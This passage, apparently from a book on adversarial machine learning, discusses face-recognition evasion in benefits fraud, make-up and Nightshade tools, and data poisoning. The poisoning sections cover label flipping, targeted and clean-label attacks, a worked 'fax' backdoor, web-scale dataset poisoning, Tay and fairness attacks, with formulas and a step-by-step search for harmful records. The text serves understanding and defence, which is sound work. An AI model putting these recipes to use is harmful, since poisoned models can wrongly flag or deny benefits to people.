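In a case that Vassilev and colleagues date to 2022, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California announced in *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* that the man, Eric Jaklitsch, had stolen unemployment benefits and disaster loans. His convictions included aggravated identity theft, so the claims were in real people's names.

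The wigs suggest that he combined forgery with dodging. If the licences carried the victims' names and his own photograph, the selfie and the licence did show the same man, so the face match was correct and the error was in accepting the forged licence. The wigs would have helped against a different check, a search for one face behind many claims. If this inference is right, a more accurate matching model might not have stopped him.

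ID.me argues that when a criminal already has a victim's personal data, a phone in her name and a convincing identity document, the selfie is the only check left to protect her. That is a good reason to have some check of this kind, but it doesn't settle what should happen to honest people who fail it.

### What the checks did to honest claimants

The attacks led to stricter checks for everyone. NELP's *ID Verification*, published by an American workers' rights organisation, reports that in December 2020 Congress required identity checks for pandemic benefits. Overwhelmed state agencies often bought relatively untested systems in a hurry, and most also applied the checks to regular unemployment benefits, where identity fraud had been rare. According to Krebs on Security (2021), ID.me asked for pictures of an identity document, copies of utility or insurance bills, and details of the claimant's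 mobile phone service. Claimants who lacked one of these might need a recorded video call.

Human Rights Watch's *Facial Recognition Problems Denying US Workers Unemployment Lifeline* (2021) describes a grocery delivery worker in Houston, a mother of two who was barely paying her rent. She applied for benefits in January 2021. Texas refused her on 9 February because she had failed an automated identity check, and she never received the money. In ABC Action News' *Facial recognition meant to stop unemployment fraud is blocking legitimate applicants*, a Florida woman named Armstrong says she sent her licence and social security number to ID.me "over and over and over". She won her appeal against the state's decision, but when the reporters met her she had still not been paid and could not get into her account.

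California's unemployment agency kept a log of complaints about ID.me. Techdirt (2022) found that one concerned a transgender applicant whom the system had blocked because the gender on their licence did not match their passport. Another applicant had passed the check, but their claim was still on hold six weeks later. These accounts show that honest people went without benefits, but not how often. Face matching was not always the cause, since the first problem came from mismatched documents and the second arose after the check.

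The US Department of Labor's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), issued an urgent warning about face recognition in its *Alert Memorandum* (2023). MeriTalk reported that 24 of the 53 state agencies surveyed used a contractor with face recognition. State agencies told the OIG that the technology was good at catching fraud. But people with outdated phones or few technical skills could not submit photographs of the quality the system needed, according to The Washington Times (2023). The OIG recommended clear and fair alternatives to face recognition. That recommendation is now marked as closed, but this does not by itself show that claimants in every state have an alternative they can use.

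Even a fairly accurate check can stop more honest people than impostors, because far more honest people apply. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 2,000 of them are wearing masks, in line with Hall's 2 per cent. If the check wrongly fails 3 per cent of the other 98,000 (an invented rate), it blocks 2,940 honest people. Many of them would get through on a video call, but they all have to wait for it, usually while they have no wages.

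### Who counts as an attacker

The fraudsters who wore masks to deceive ID.me were stealing from people. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that security researchers call anyone who interferes with a system an "attacker", and that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. In 2019 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for machine learning "incapable of being deceived". The paper asks who would be deceiving it. The people with a reason to deceive such a system may be the people under surveillance, who often had no say in whether a government should use it.

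Albert and colleagues describe how hardening a system against attack could make repression worse. In their scenario, a state uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks. The state adopts a method that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters then wear clothing with adversarial patterns, and the state trains its model to withstand them. When the protesters switch to specially printed glasses, the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The protesters end up under more invasive surveillance than when they started. Albert and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched, but they cite existing work for several of the steps, including recognising partly covered faces, the printed glasses and identifying people by gait.

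Attacks can also uncover abuses. Someone who suspects that a company trained a model on her photograph can probe the model for signs of it, which may help her bring a court case. An investigator can try to reconstruct a lender's model to find out whether race or gender affects its decisions. Defences against data thieves would also block these uses.

The argument applies less well to a benefits check. A successful attack there harms another claimant, and a stricter threshold for comparing a selfie with an identity card does not help the police find anyone in a crowd. But a benefits office and a secret police force could both use a model that recognises faces through masks and patterns. Whether hardening protects or endangers people therefore depends largely on who runs the system, and a developer who publishes such a model has little control over that.

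Albert and colleagues want vendors to examine their customers' human rights records and to refuse to harden systems for governments that would use them against protesters. They also propose features that log how customers use a system and what attacks it faces. Such a log could be dangerous if police had it, because it would show them who came to a protest in disguise. Albert and colleagues model their proposals on efforts to curb the abuse of spyware, and they concede that voluntary measures have struggled there.

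### Painted faces and edited photographs

Protesters who want to avoid recognition can expect only modest protection from face paint. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, computed patterns of coloured stripes and chevrons that work on any face and take five to ten minutes to paint. They took 1,120 photographs of 20 people, with and without paint, and tested ten recognition models on them. Average accuracy was 99.5 per cent on bare faces, 94.9 per cent with a random pattern and 80.2 per cent with the best computed one. One version of FaceNet fell to 48.7 per cent, but five of the ten models stayed above 90 per cent.

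The same pattern had looked far more effective in simulation, where an image generator painted it onto existing photographs and average accuracy fell to 26.2 per cent. Tests that use only edited images can therefore greatly overstate how well make-up protects people from face recognition.

None of the ten models was a deployed system, although several participants said the paint had stopped them from unlocking their phones. A phone's threshold for a match is probably strict because the phone must not unlock for strangers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that the paint might also work better against searches of very large databases, which need strict thresholds too. They did not test this, and police willing to check a list of weak matches by eye would have less need for a strict threshold. The researchers say that covering the face is simpler and gives stronger anonymity, and they present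 the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

Other tools protect photographs that people post online. *MASQUE* (Kwon and Zhang, 2025) uses an image generator to add make-up to a picture from a written request such as "red lipstick", while reducing the picture's similarity to others of the same person. Across four open models and two sets of photographs, the edited pictures escaped identification 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.75 per cent for unedited pictures. On two commercial services, Face++ and Luxand, the edited pictures received lower similarity scores than pictures edited with rival tools.

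Kwon and Zhang did not test what happens when whoever runs the face recognition adapts, for example by smoothing the picture, removing the make-up or retraining the model on edited faces. This is the main reason to worry that the tool gives its users a false sense of security. Unlike a protester, who can change her disguise before the next march, someone who posts an edited picture cannot change the copies that others have saved. If a better model arrives in two years, it can identify her in all of them, including pictures that she would have kept private if she had not trusted the tool.

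The other objection is that the tools can harm third parties. Many earlier make-up tools used impersonation, making the user's picture resemble a chosen person. Kwon and Zhang warn that a user could commit a crime and leave that person as the suspect. They recommend dodging instead, because the user cannot choose whom the system mistakes her for. Dodging makes it harder to frame someone deliberately, but the system can still match the user to the wrong person. In Fitzsimmons and Czajka's experiment with reflections, the most frequent wrong match on two models was a person nobody had chosen. It is unknown whether make-up causes such matches as often.

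### Nightshade and poisoning as protest

Some artists tamper with training data for similar reasons. Companies train image generators on pictures and captions from the web, often without asking the people who made them. In January 2024, Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program that alters a picture before the artist posts it. A picture of a dog, for instance, still looks like a dog to people and is still captioned as one, but the alteration gives it the features by which a model recognises a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures and captions starts to produce cats when a user asks for a dog.

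In the group's experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available generator, responded to one such word, and the damage spread to related words. The researchers did the poisoning and the training themselves, so the experiments do not show that Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator. Developers can also filter out or clean the altered pictures. In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that detected Nightshade's alterations with 99.98 per cent accuracy and could largely remove them.

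Zhao's group intends Nightshade to make training on unlicensed pictures so expensive that companies will prefer to buy licences. Nightshade could still do this if companies have to run every picture through a cleaning program, though an automatic program adds little to the cost. An artist who posts work only because she trusts Nightshade runs the same risk as someone who trusts digital make-up.

Supporters reply that poisoning harms only those who collect pictures without permission. That is true of the company that scrapes the pictures, but people copy and share training sets. A student or a small charity may later train on the poisoned pictures without knowing where they came from, and may be less able than a large company to pay for removing the poison.

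## Corrupting the data a model is trained on

Unlike an evasion attack, data poisoning can harm people whose own input data are accurate. For example, relabelled old cases in the training data pushed Marta's score over the threshold.

### Two nested problems

The developer of the benefits office's model has to find the weights that best fit the past cases. The attacker's problem is wrapped around the developer's: he has to choose cases so that the best-fitting weights produce the errors he wants. This is known as a bilevel problem. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, use a formula that in simplified form looks like this:

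choose δ to maximise J(V, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises J(D ∪ P(δ), θ)

The second line is the developer's problem. θ (theta) is the list of weights, D is the set of genuine cases, and P(δ) is the set of cases the attacker controls, after he makes the changes δ. The sign ∪ means the developer trains on both sets together. J measures error, as in the section on evasion, and θ* is the finished model. The first line is the attacker's problem. V is a set of genuine cases not used in training, and the attacker looks for the changes δ that make the finished model do worst on V.

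An attacker who wants only certain errors replaces the first line:

choose δ to minimise J(V, θ*) + J(T, θ*)

T contains the cases the attacker wants the model to mislabel, with the false labels he wants it to give them. The second term makes the model produce those labels, while the first keeps it accurate on everything else so that nobody becomes suspicious. For a backdoor, T consists of cases that carry the trigger.

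Every change to a record changes θ*, so strictly speaking the attacker has to train a new model to find out whether each change helped. Training takes a moment with the office's formula but can take days with a large neural network, so attackers use approximations, surrogate models or rules of thumb. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues considered it an open question whether anyone could seriously degrade a large network's overall accuracy under practical conditions. Narrower goals are often much easier to achieve than a general loss of accuracy.

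### Flipped labels and availability poisoning

The simplest method is to change only the labels. Suppose the office replaces its formula with a more flexible model, which scores each claim at roughly the fraud rate among similar past cases. Of the 10,000 cases, 400 have the same figures as Marta's claim. Caseworkers recorded fraud in 172 of them, so her claim scores 0.43. An insider then relabels 70 of the 228 honest cases as fraud. This raises the rate to 242 in 400, or 0.605, so her claim goes to a caseworker. The insider has changed only 0.7 per cent of the labels, but every future claimant with the same figures will be flagged too.

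To make the whole model useless, which is called availability poisoning, he would have to change far more labels. If he set every label by coin toss, about half would be wrong. The model would find no pattern, give every claim a score near 0.5 and send nobody to an investigator. Any test on cases with reliable labels would reveal the damage. He could do more harm per label by choosing which ones to flip, but there are far too many combinations to check them all, so in practice he would settle for a good approximation of the best one.

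Availability poisoning can also work with correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on a spam filter in which researchers created junk emails containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The emails were correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. It then blocked more legitimate mail, and people switch off a filter that blocks enough of it.

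### Targeted poisoning of one person's case

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong result for a particular person or case and normal results for everyone else. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the crudest way to do this on 30 public tables of numerical records, one containing credit card data. For each of 1,480 target records, Alparslan replaced one past record with an exact copy of the target, but with the wrong label. The models had between 432 and 2,400 past records to learn from, so the false record made up between 0.04 and 0.23 per cent of them.

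The next table shows how often this reversed a prediction that had been correct.

| Model | Correct predictions reversed by one false record |
|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 98.7% |
| TabPFN (a tabular foundation model) | 65% |
| TabICL (a tabular foundation model) | 53% |
| CatBoost (decision trees built one after another) | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

A tabular foundation model uses the office's past cases each time it scores a new one, instead of learning a rule from them in advance, so a false record takes effect immediately. With three falsely labelled copies of a record in the data, TabPFN and TabICL almost always predicted that record wrongly, but their accuracy in ranking the other records changed by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Copies with the correct label reversed almost no predictions, so the false label caused the errors.

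These averages cover all 30 tables and are not an error rate for credit decisions. On most tables, one false record reversed at least half of the two foundation models' correct predictions, but on a few it reversed almost none. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier research for reporting average success rates, which hid how much harder some individual targets are to attack than others.

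The office's original formula is a logistic regression whose few weights have to fit 10,000 cases at once, so one false copy of Marta's record would barely affect it. A single copy would also have little effect on the flexible model, because 400 genuine cases share her figures. In Alparslan's experiment, a single false copy never outweighed an identical genuine record with the right label.

But suppose the office switches to a random forest and records fifty details about each claimant to catch more fraud. Now no past case is identical to Marta's, and one false record might be enough to send her to an investigator. The attacker would need to know her details before she applied, so it would probably be an insider or someone close to her. Logistic regression was the least accurate model in the experiment before any attack, so an office that chose it for safety would probably make more mistakes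 when no one was attacking it.

A medical version could be more dangerous. Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of an attacker who relabels tumours with rare cell features from malignant to benign. A model trained on those records could miss the same rare cancers in future patients. This is an illustration, without a measured effect. (An attacker can also aim at a whole group, such as older patients or foreign nationals, which the next section covers.)

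### Clean-label poisoning

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker has no control over the labels, so he alters the examples themselves.

Image models, like the face recognition models described earlier, convert each picture into a list of numbers. Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake a certain photograph of a dog, z, for a cat. He takes a picture of a cat, x, and looks for a small change δ that brings the two lists as close together as possible:

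choose δ to minimise ‖list(x + δ) − list(z)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the lists. The altered picture still looks like a cat, so a person checking the training data sees that it matches its label, "cat", and accepts it. The model learns to associate lists like this one with "cat", so it later labels the photograph of the dog "cat" too. Nightshade, the artists' tool, exploits the same difference between what people see and what a model computes.

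The method works best when a developer takes a ready-made model and retrains only its last step, because the rest of the model still produces the same lists. If the developer trains the whole model from scratch, the lists change, and the altered cat's list may no longer be close to the dog's. Attackers can partly overcome this by designing the picture against several surrogate models at once. Cinà and colleagues say that the results of such attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect need more study.

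### Backdoors

In the first backdoor attack, BadNets (2017), researchers added a small patch to some training images and gave those images a label of their choice. The trained model then gave the same label to any image with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition, so a person could wear the trigger in front of a camera without looking suspicious.

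A benefits form can contain a trigger too. Suppose the office adds a fourth input, which is 1 if the claimant asks for contact by fax and 0 otherwise. No genuine claimant has chosen fax for years. A contractor who enters the old cases picks 50 clear frauds, or 0.5 per cent of the total, and changes their contact method to fax and their label to honest. The model can fit these cases without misjudging thousands of others only by giving fax a large negative weight, say −5, while the other weights hardly change.

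A fraudster then applies with an income gap of 6, two moves and two missing documents. Normally z would be −3 + 4.8 + 1.0 + 1.2 = 4.0, giving a score of 0.98. But he ticks "fax", which lowers z to −1 and his score to 0.27. The office pays him without a caseworker seeing the claim.

Marta does not tick "fax", so her score is still 0.43. But the contractor could have trained the model to treat "fax" as a sign of fraud by relabelling 50 honest cases as fraud. Anyone able to edit a claimant's contact details could then get her sent to an investigator by ticking "fax", which nobody thinks of as evidence.

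Ordinary accuracy tests do not detect either the backdoor or the targeted attack. An office usually tests a model on past cases that it kept out of training. Marta's new claim is not among them, and even if it were, one extra error in 2,000 test cases would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The backdoor has no effect on test cases without the trigger. If the office takes its test cases from the corrupted archive, they may include some of the false fax cases, and the test will then count the model as correct when it passes a fraudulent claim.

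*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors on images of handwritten digits and clothing. The backdoors worked on 96.7 to 100 per cent of the images containing the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 1.2 percentage points of normal for the digits and fell by at most 3.3 points for the clothing.

Similar attacks are possible on records, though a crude trigger may be easier to spot. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one trigger sets the chosen fields to ten standard deviations above average. A simple check for impossible values would catch that trigger but not the fax box.

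A gang could also plant the fax backdoor without changing any labels. Its members would file claims that look suspicious but have an innocent explanation, such as the travel refunds in Marta's payroll record, and ask for contact by fax each time. Caseworkers would investigate, find nothing wrong and correctly record the claims as honest. After the office next retrained its model, asking for contact by fax would count in a claimant's favour. This is an inference from how the model learns. The plan would need dozens of real claimants and take a year.

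### How attackers reach the training data

Insiders who can edit old files don't need the tricks that outsiders rely on. Alparslan points out that if the office uses a tabular foundation model on live records, an insider could also add a false record shortly before a decision and delete it afterwards.

Outsiders can corrupt web data by buying lapsed domains or timing edits to Wikipedia, the two methods mentioned at the start. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much data each method could have corrupted. In 2023, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of web addresses and captions for about 400 million images, for $60 a year. The captions are fixed in the list, so the attacker could have changed only the images.

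To find out whether developers still used such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought several lapsed domains for each of ten datasets. They counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned, but sent back only error messages. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of LAION-400M, on their own computers. The domains those images came from would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered dataset mislabelled a chosen picture in 60 per cent of trials. In a second test, poisoned data made a filter classify a chosen harmless picture as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time, which means an attack like that could suppress lawful images.

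Carlini and colleagues also examined the snapshots of Wikipedia that are used as training data. Work on each snapshot began on the 1st or 20th of the month, and the program copied articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given page, usually to within about half an hour. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but false text added just before a page was copied would stay in the snapshot. The researchers estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5 per cent of English articles, and up to 25.3 per cent in some other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

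The study is now partly out of date. The researchers warned the people who maintained the datasets, and six of the ten lists gained digital fingerprints that show whether a picture has changed. The researchers also checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the domain trick, and found none.

Outsiders can also corrupt training data through user feedback. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Without breaking into any system, users sent it offensive messages, and it began to post offensive statements of its own. Microsoft took it down within a day. The attack was closest to availability poisoning, because it spoiled the chatbot's behaviour towards everyone and involved no trigger or chosen victim.

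An attacker can also corrupt a model that several hospitals or banks train together. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. This keeps the records private, but it also prevents the server from inspecting them. Suppose an intruder at one of ten hospitals wants to move a weight by −5. If the other nine report no change, he can report −50, which makes the average −5. NIST calls this model poisoning, because the attacker alters the weights directly. Vassilev and colleagues note that ruining such a model for everybody usually requires control of many participants. Most backdoors planted this way also fade if the corrupted participant stops taking part regularly.

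Finally, a dataset or model that a developer gets from someone else may already be poisoned. Researchers have designed backdoors that remain after a developer retrains the last layers of a ready-made model on clean data. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) also considers an untrusted contractor who trains the whole model for a client. The client can test the model's accuracy but may never see the data the contractor actually used.

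### How realistic the attacks are

Researchers have often assumed that attackers have more access than is realistic. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. 71.6 per cent of them said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6 per cent said that the data were public. Only 4.7 per cent gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which a backdoor attack needs. By contrast, of the 16 academic poisoning studies compared in the paper, 13 altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data and the other three altered more.

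Training data that outsiders cannot access may still come from public sources. Among surveyed practitioners with such data, 47.1 per cent used no public data, but about one in six took more than half of their data from public sources. Almost half of all respondents adapted models that someone else had trained.

The criticism applies most strongly to availability attacks, because those need a large share of the data. It matters less for targeted attacks, where a single record was often enough in Alparslan's experiment if the attacker could place the right one in the right table. The survey also asked about third parties, so it does not show how many caseworkers or contractors could place such a record. Few of the respondents worked in finance, and the results may not apply to welfare offices.

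Developers of language models may be better protected than the web attacks suggest. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that developers clean web text thoroughly before training and control access to it. How much this protects them depends on how many documents an attacker needs, which a later section discusses.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. But the documented incidents are few, and most involve systems to which anyone could submit data. Besides Tay, Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Others uploaded variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, which made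 it misclassify that family of programs. Cinà and colleagues add that extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

In the cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attackers exploited the fact that the system kept learning from new data after its release. If a benefits office retrains its model every year, the model has the same weakness, but it learns much more slowly. None of these incidents involved a decision about a benefit, a loan or a diagnosis. This is somewhat reassuring, but a successful attack on one claimant might never be discovered.

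An insider would also often have an easier option, since someone who can relabel 70 old cases may well be able to flag Marta's new claim by hand. Poisoning would appeal to him mainly because it hides his part in the decision. He makes the change months earlier, in closed files that nobody has a reason to reopen, and when Marta complains, the office finds only that the model gave her a high score.

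## Poisoning that makes a model discriminate

A *fairness attack* is data poisoning meant to make a model treat one group of people worse than another. It is aimed at everyone who shares a characteristic such as sex, age or nationality, whereas the targeted attacks described above were aimed at one claimant, such as Marta.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest two motives for making a model discriminate. An attacker might profit from biased decisions on credit or loans, or might want a government agency's model to look unfair so that people stop trusting it. An attacker with the second motive may not care which group is harmed. Prejudice is an obvious third motive.

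### Measures of group disparity

Suppose a model answers yes (the favourable output) or no for members of groups A and B. Write yes(A) for the share of group A that gets a yes. Two common measures compare these shares directly:

disparate impact ratio = yes(B) / yes(A)

statistical parity difference = |yes(A) − yes(B)|

B is the group that does worse. If both groups get a yes equally often, the ratio is 1 and the difference is 0. The four-fifths rule sets 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) attributes this rule to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

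The third measure also depends on who should have got a yes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deserving people who get a yes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of undeserving people who get one.

equalised odds difference = the larger of |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| and |FPR(A) − FPR(B)|

These measures can give conflicting results. If 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would repay a loan, a lender with a perfect model approves exactly those people. The equalised odds difference is 0, but the parity difference is 0.2, and the ratio of approval rates, 0.67, fails the four-fifths rule.

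The ratio can also miss a serious disparity when the harmful output is rare. If a benefits office investigates 2 per cent of group A and 4 per cent of group B, members of B are twice as likely to be investigated, but the ratio of the shares not investigated is 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98, which easily passes.

### How 21 records can reverse a group's decisions

Suppose a very simple model predicts whichever label is more common in a person's group. The training data contain 300 favourable and 200 unfavourable records for group A, and 260 favourable and 240 unfavourable for group B, so the model gives everyone the favourable output.

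An attacker then adds 21 unfavourable records to group B. The group now has 260 favourable records and 261 unfavourable ones, so the model gives everyone in B the unfavourable output. The next table shows the results of both models on the original 1,000 records.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 54% |
| Share of A with the favourable output | 100% | 100% |
| Share of B with the favourable output | 100% | 0% |
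| Disparate impact ratio | 1 | 0 |
| Statistical parity difference | 0 | 1 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0 | 1 |

All three disparity measures go from one extreme to the other, while accuracy falls by two percentage points. The model now wrongly refuses 260 people in B, but it also correctly refuses 240 whom it used to approve by mistake, so accuracy reflects a net increase of only 20 errors.

The attack needed few false records and was hard to notice because group B's records were split almost evenly between favourable and unfavourable. With 400 favourable and 100 unfavourable records in group B, the attacker would have needed 301 false ones, and accuracy would have dropped from 70 to 40 per cent.

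Someone who prepares the data could also get the same result without inventing anything, by leaving out 21 genuine favourable records from B. The count would then be 239 to 240. Every remaining record would be true, so checking them one by one would not reveal the attack.

### Searching for the most harmful record

Real models use many inputs, so the attacker has to work out which false records will do the most damage. Solans and colleagues treat this as a bilevel problem, like the poisoning attacks in the previous section, but with a different goal for the attacker:

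choose the false record to maximise (error on B, if every member's correct answer were yes) + λ × (error on A, if every member's correct answer were no)

The formula sets the "correct" answer to yes for everyone in B and no for everyone in A, so a model's error is large only if it says no to members of B and yes to members of A. The number λ (lambda) is the size of B divided by the size of A, which keeps the larger group from dominating the sum.

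The search then goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes a genuine record at random and reverses its label. If he started with a record that the model already classified correctly, small changes to it might have no effect, and the search would never get going.
2. He trains the model with this record included.
3. He calculates how the sum above would change if he raised each figure in the record slightly. The figure affects the weights, and the weights affect the sum, so he multiplies the two effects. He does not have to retrain the model for every figure. Training ends where the slope of the training error is zero, and from that condition he can calculate how the weights would shift.
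4. He moves the figures a small step in the direction that increases the sum, but keeps them within the range found in genuine records.
5. He repeats steps 2 to 4 until the gain becomes negligible, and then starts on another record.

Solans and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica published. The task is to predict who will be rearrested within two years of leaving jail. They tried a white-box attack and a black-box attack. In the black-box attack, the attacker used a surrogate model trained on similar data to design the poisoned records.

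Both attacks increased the disparity between groups and had a smaller effect on accuracy. The white-box attack grew steadily stronger as the researchers added records. The black-box attack became erratic once poisoned records exceeded about 20 per cent, and accuracy then fell so sharply that someone would probably notice. An ordinary poisoning attack, designed only to reduce accuracy, had much less effect on fairness.

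Records designed against logistic regression also worked well against support vector machines (another way of drawing a line between two classes) and naive Bayes (a simple model based on probabilities). They had less effect on decision trees and random forests. So an attacker who doesn't know which kind of model an office uses can't be sure the records will work.

In a separate test on synthetic data, the disparity came mainly from undeserved favourable outputs for the privileged group, and fewer deserving people in the unprivileged group were refused than before the attack. On the COMPAS data, however, the attack also increased wrongful unfavourable outputs for the unprivileged group. If a welfare office wrongly pays more people in the privileged group, the unprivileged group may lose nothing. But if jobs or loans are limited, undeserved offers to one group come at the other's expense.

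### Anchoring attacks

Mehrabi and colleagues offer a quicker method, the anchoring attack, which needs no gradients. The attacker picks a person in the disadvantaged group who has a favourable label, then adds records for the same group with identical or nearly identical figures but an unfavourable label. In the advantaged group, the attacker picks a person with an unfavourable label and adds similar records with a favourable one. The false records shift the model's predictions for similar people towards the false labels.

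The attacker can choose these people at random, or choose those who resemble the largest number of others in the data. The second choice could affect more people, but it may take more false records to counteract the genuine records of similar people.

They also designed a slower attack that adjusts the records by gradient. It maximises the model's ordinary error plus a multiple of this quantity:

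average of (group − average group) × (distance from the decision line)

The group value is 1 for an advantaged person and 0 for a disadvantaged one, and the distance is positive on the favourable side of the line. The quantity grows as the advantaged group moves further to the favourable side and the disadvantaged group moves further to the unfavourable side. By changing the multiple, the attacker sets the balance between damaging fairness and damaging accuracy.

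The researchers tested both attacks on German credit records, the COMPAS dataset, and a survey used to predict whether someone had ever taken cocaine, with gender as the targeted characteristic. The gradient attack increased disparity most. The anchoring attack generally reduced accuracy less, so it would better suit an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

Other researchers had some trouble confirming this in two 2022 papers, both titled *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues could not reproduce the results from the original paper alone and found it difficult even with the original code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they found support for three of the five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues confirmed most of the claims and published corrections. The basic idea seems sound, but the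 exact strength of the attacks is less certain.

Nalmpantis and colleagues also ran the method in reverse to make data less biased. Amsterdam's developers likewise changed the weight of training records to reduce a disparity. Anyone with the access to make such a correction could also make the disparity worse.

### Why a fairness constraint can make poisoning easier

An office worried about discrimination might require its model to have similar error rates in both groups, but this can backfire if someone has poisoned the training data. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020), Chang, Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression with versions that had to keep the equalised odds difference on the training data below a limit. They added poisoned records equal to 10 per cent of the clean data. In the test below, the attacker could only choose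 which genuine records to add, not change any figure or label.

| Limit on the difference in training | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned data | Equalised odds difference, clean data | Equalised odds difference, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 87.6% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 87.4% | 71.6% | 0.07 | 0.53 |

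The researchers measured unfairness on COMPAS records held out for testing, with race as the group characteristic. The stricter the limit, the more unfair the model became after poisoning. All three constrained models were more unfair than the ordinary one.

This is because the constraint gives small groups a large influence. Equalised odds compares two groups' error rates separately for people with favourable and unfavourable labels, which makes four subgroups. Each subgroup's error rate counts equally, however few people are in it.

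In this experiment, the smallest subgroup made up 7.2 per cent of about 2,111 clean records, or roughly 152 people. The attacker added about 211 records, most of them to this subgroup. If all of them had gone there, and the model had classified every genuine record correctly and every added one wrongly, the subgroup's error rate would have been 211 / 363, or 58 per cent.

An ordinary model can leave one subgroup with a 58 per cent error rate and another with 5 per cent, because 211 records are a small part of the data. A constrained model can't, so it has to fit some of the added records, make more mistakes elsewhere, or both. In the experiment, ordinary models got almost none of the added records right, while models with a limit of 0.01 got about 20 per cent right. The constrained models also lost much of their accuracy on the larger racial group.

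The table slightly favours the ordinary model, because the attack on it did not take fairness into account. But when Chang and colleagues used the same attack on the constrained models, accuracy still fell to between 70.8 and 81.5 per cent.

A bigger problem is how the researchers prepared the data. Logistic regression was right only 66.6 per cent of the time on the full COMPAS data, so they kept only the 60 per cent of records that were easiest to predict. This also shrank the smallest subgroup from about 17 per cent of the records to 7.2 per cent, which made it easier to overwhelm. They then gave the attacker the discarded records. A real office's data would be messier, and its smallest subgroup might be larger.

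The effect was weaker on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. With a limit of 0, the attack lowered accuracy from 92.7 to 90.1 per cent and raised the equalised odds difference between men and women from 0.03 to 0.19. It had almost no effect on the ordinary model. The disparity is smaller than on COMPAS but perhaps more worrying, since few offices would investigate a 2.6 percentage point drop in accuracy.

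*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern on COMPAS with attacks that could target accuracy, fairness or both. One attack that targeted only fairness changed the figures in the added records. When the model's fairness constraint was loose, this attack lowered accuracy from 95.0 to 90.8 per cent and raised the equalised odds difference from 0.108 to 0.195. When the constraint was stricter, it raised the difference from 0.082 to 0.207. One attack that targeted only accuracy lowered the stricter model's accuracy by 15 percentage points but slightly reduced the difference between groups, so a large loss of accuracy is not a reliable sign of discrimination.

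These results are not a good reason to give up fairness constraints. On clean data, a limit of 0.01 reduced the difference in the table from 0.21 to 0.06. On these figures, an office that cared only about expected disparity would do better with that limit unless it put the chance of an attack this strong above about 58 per cent. For a limit of 0, the threshold is about 34 per cent. Both thresholds depend on one unusually clean dataset, but an office would need a specific reason to think an attack so likely.

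### Sorting people entirely by group

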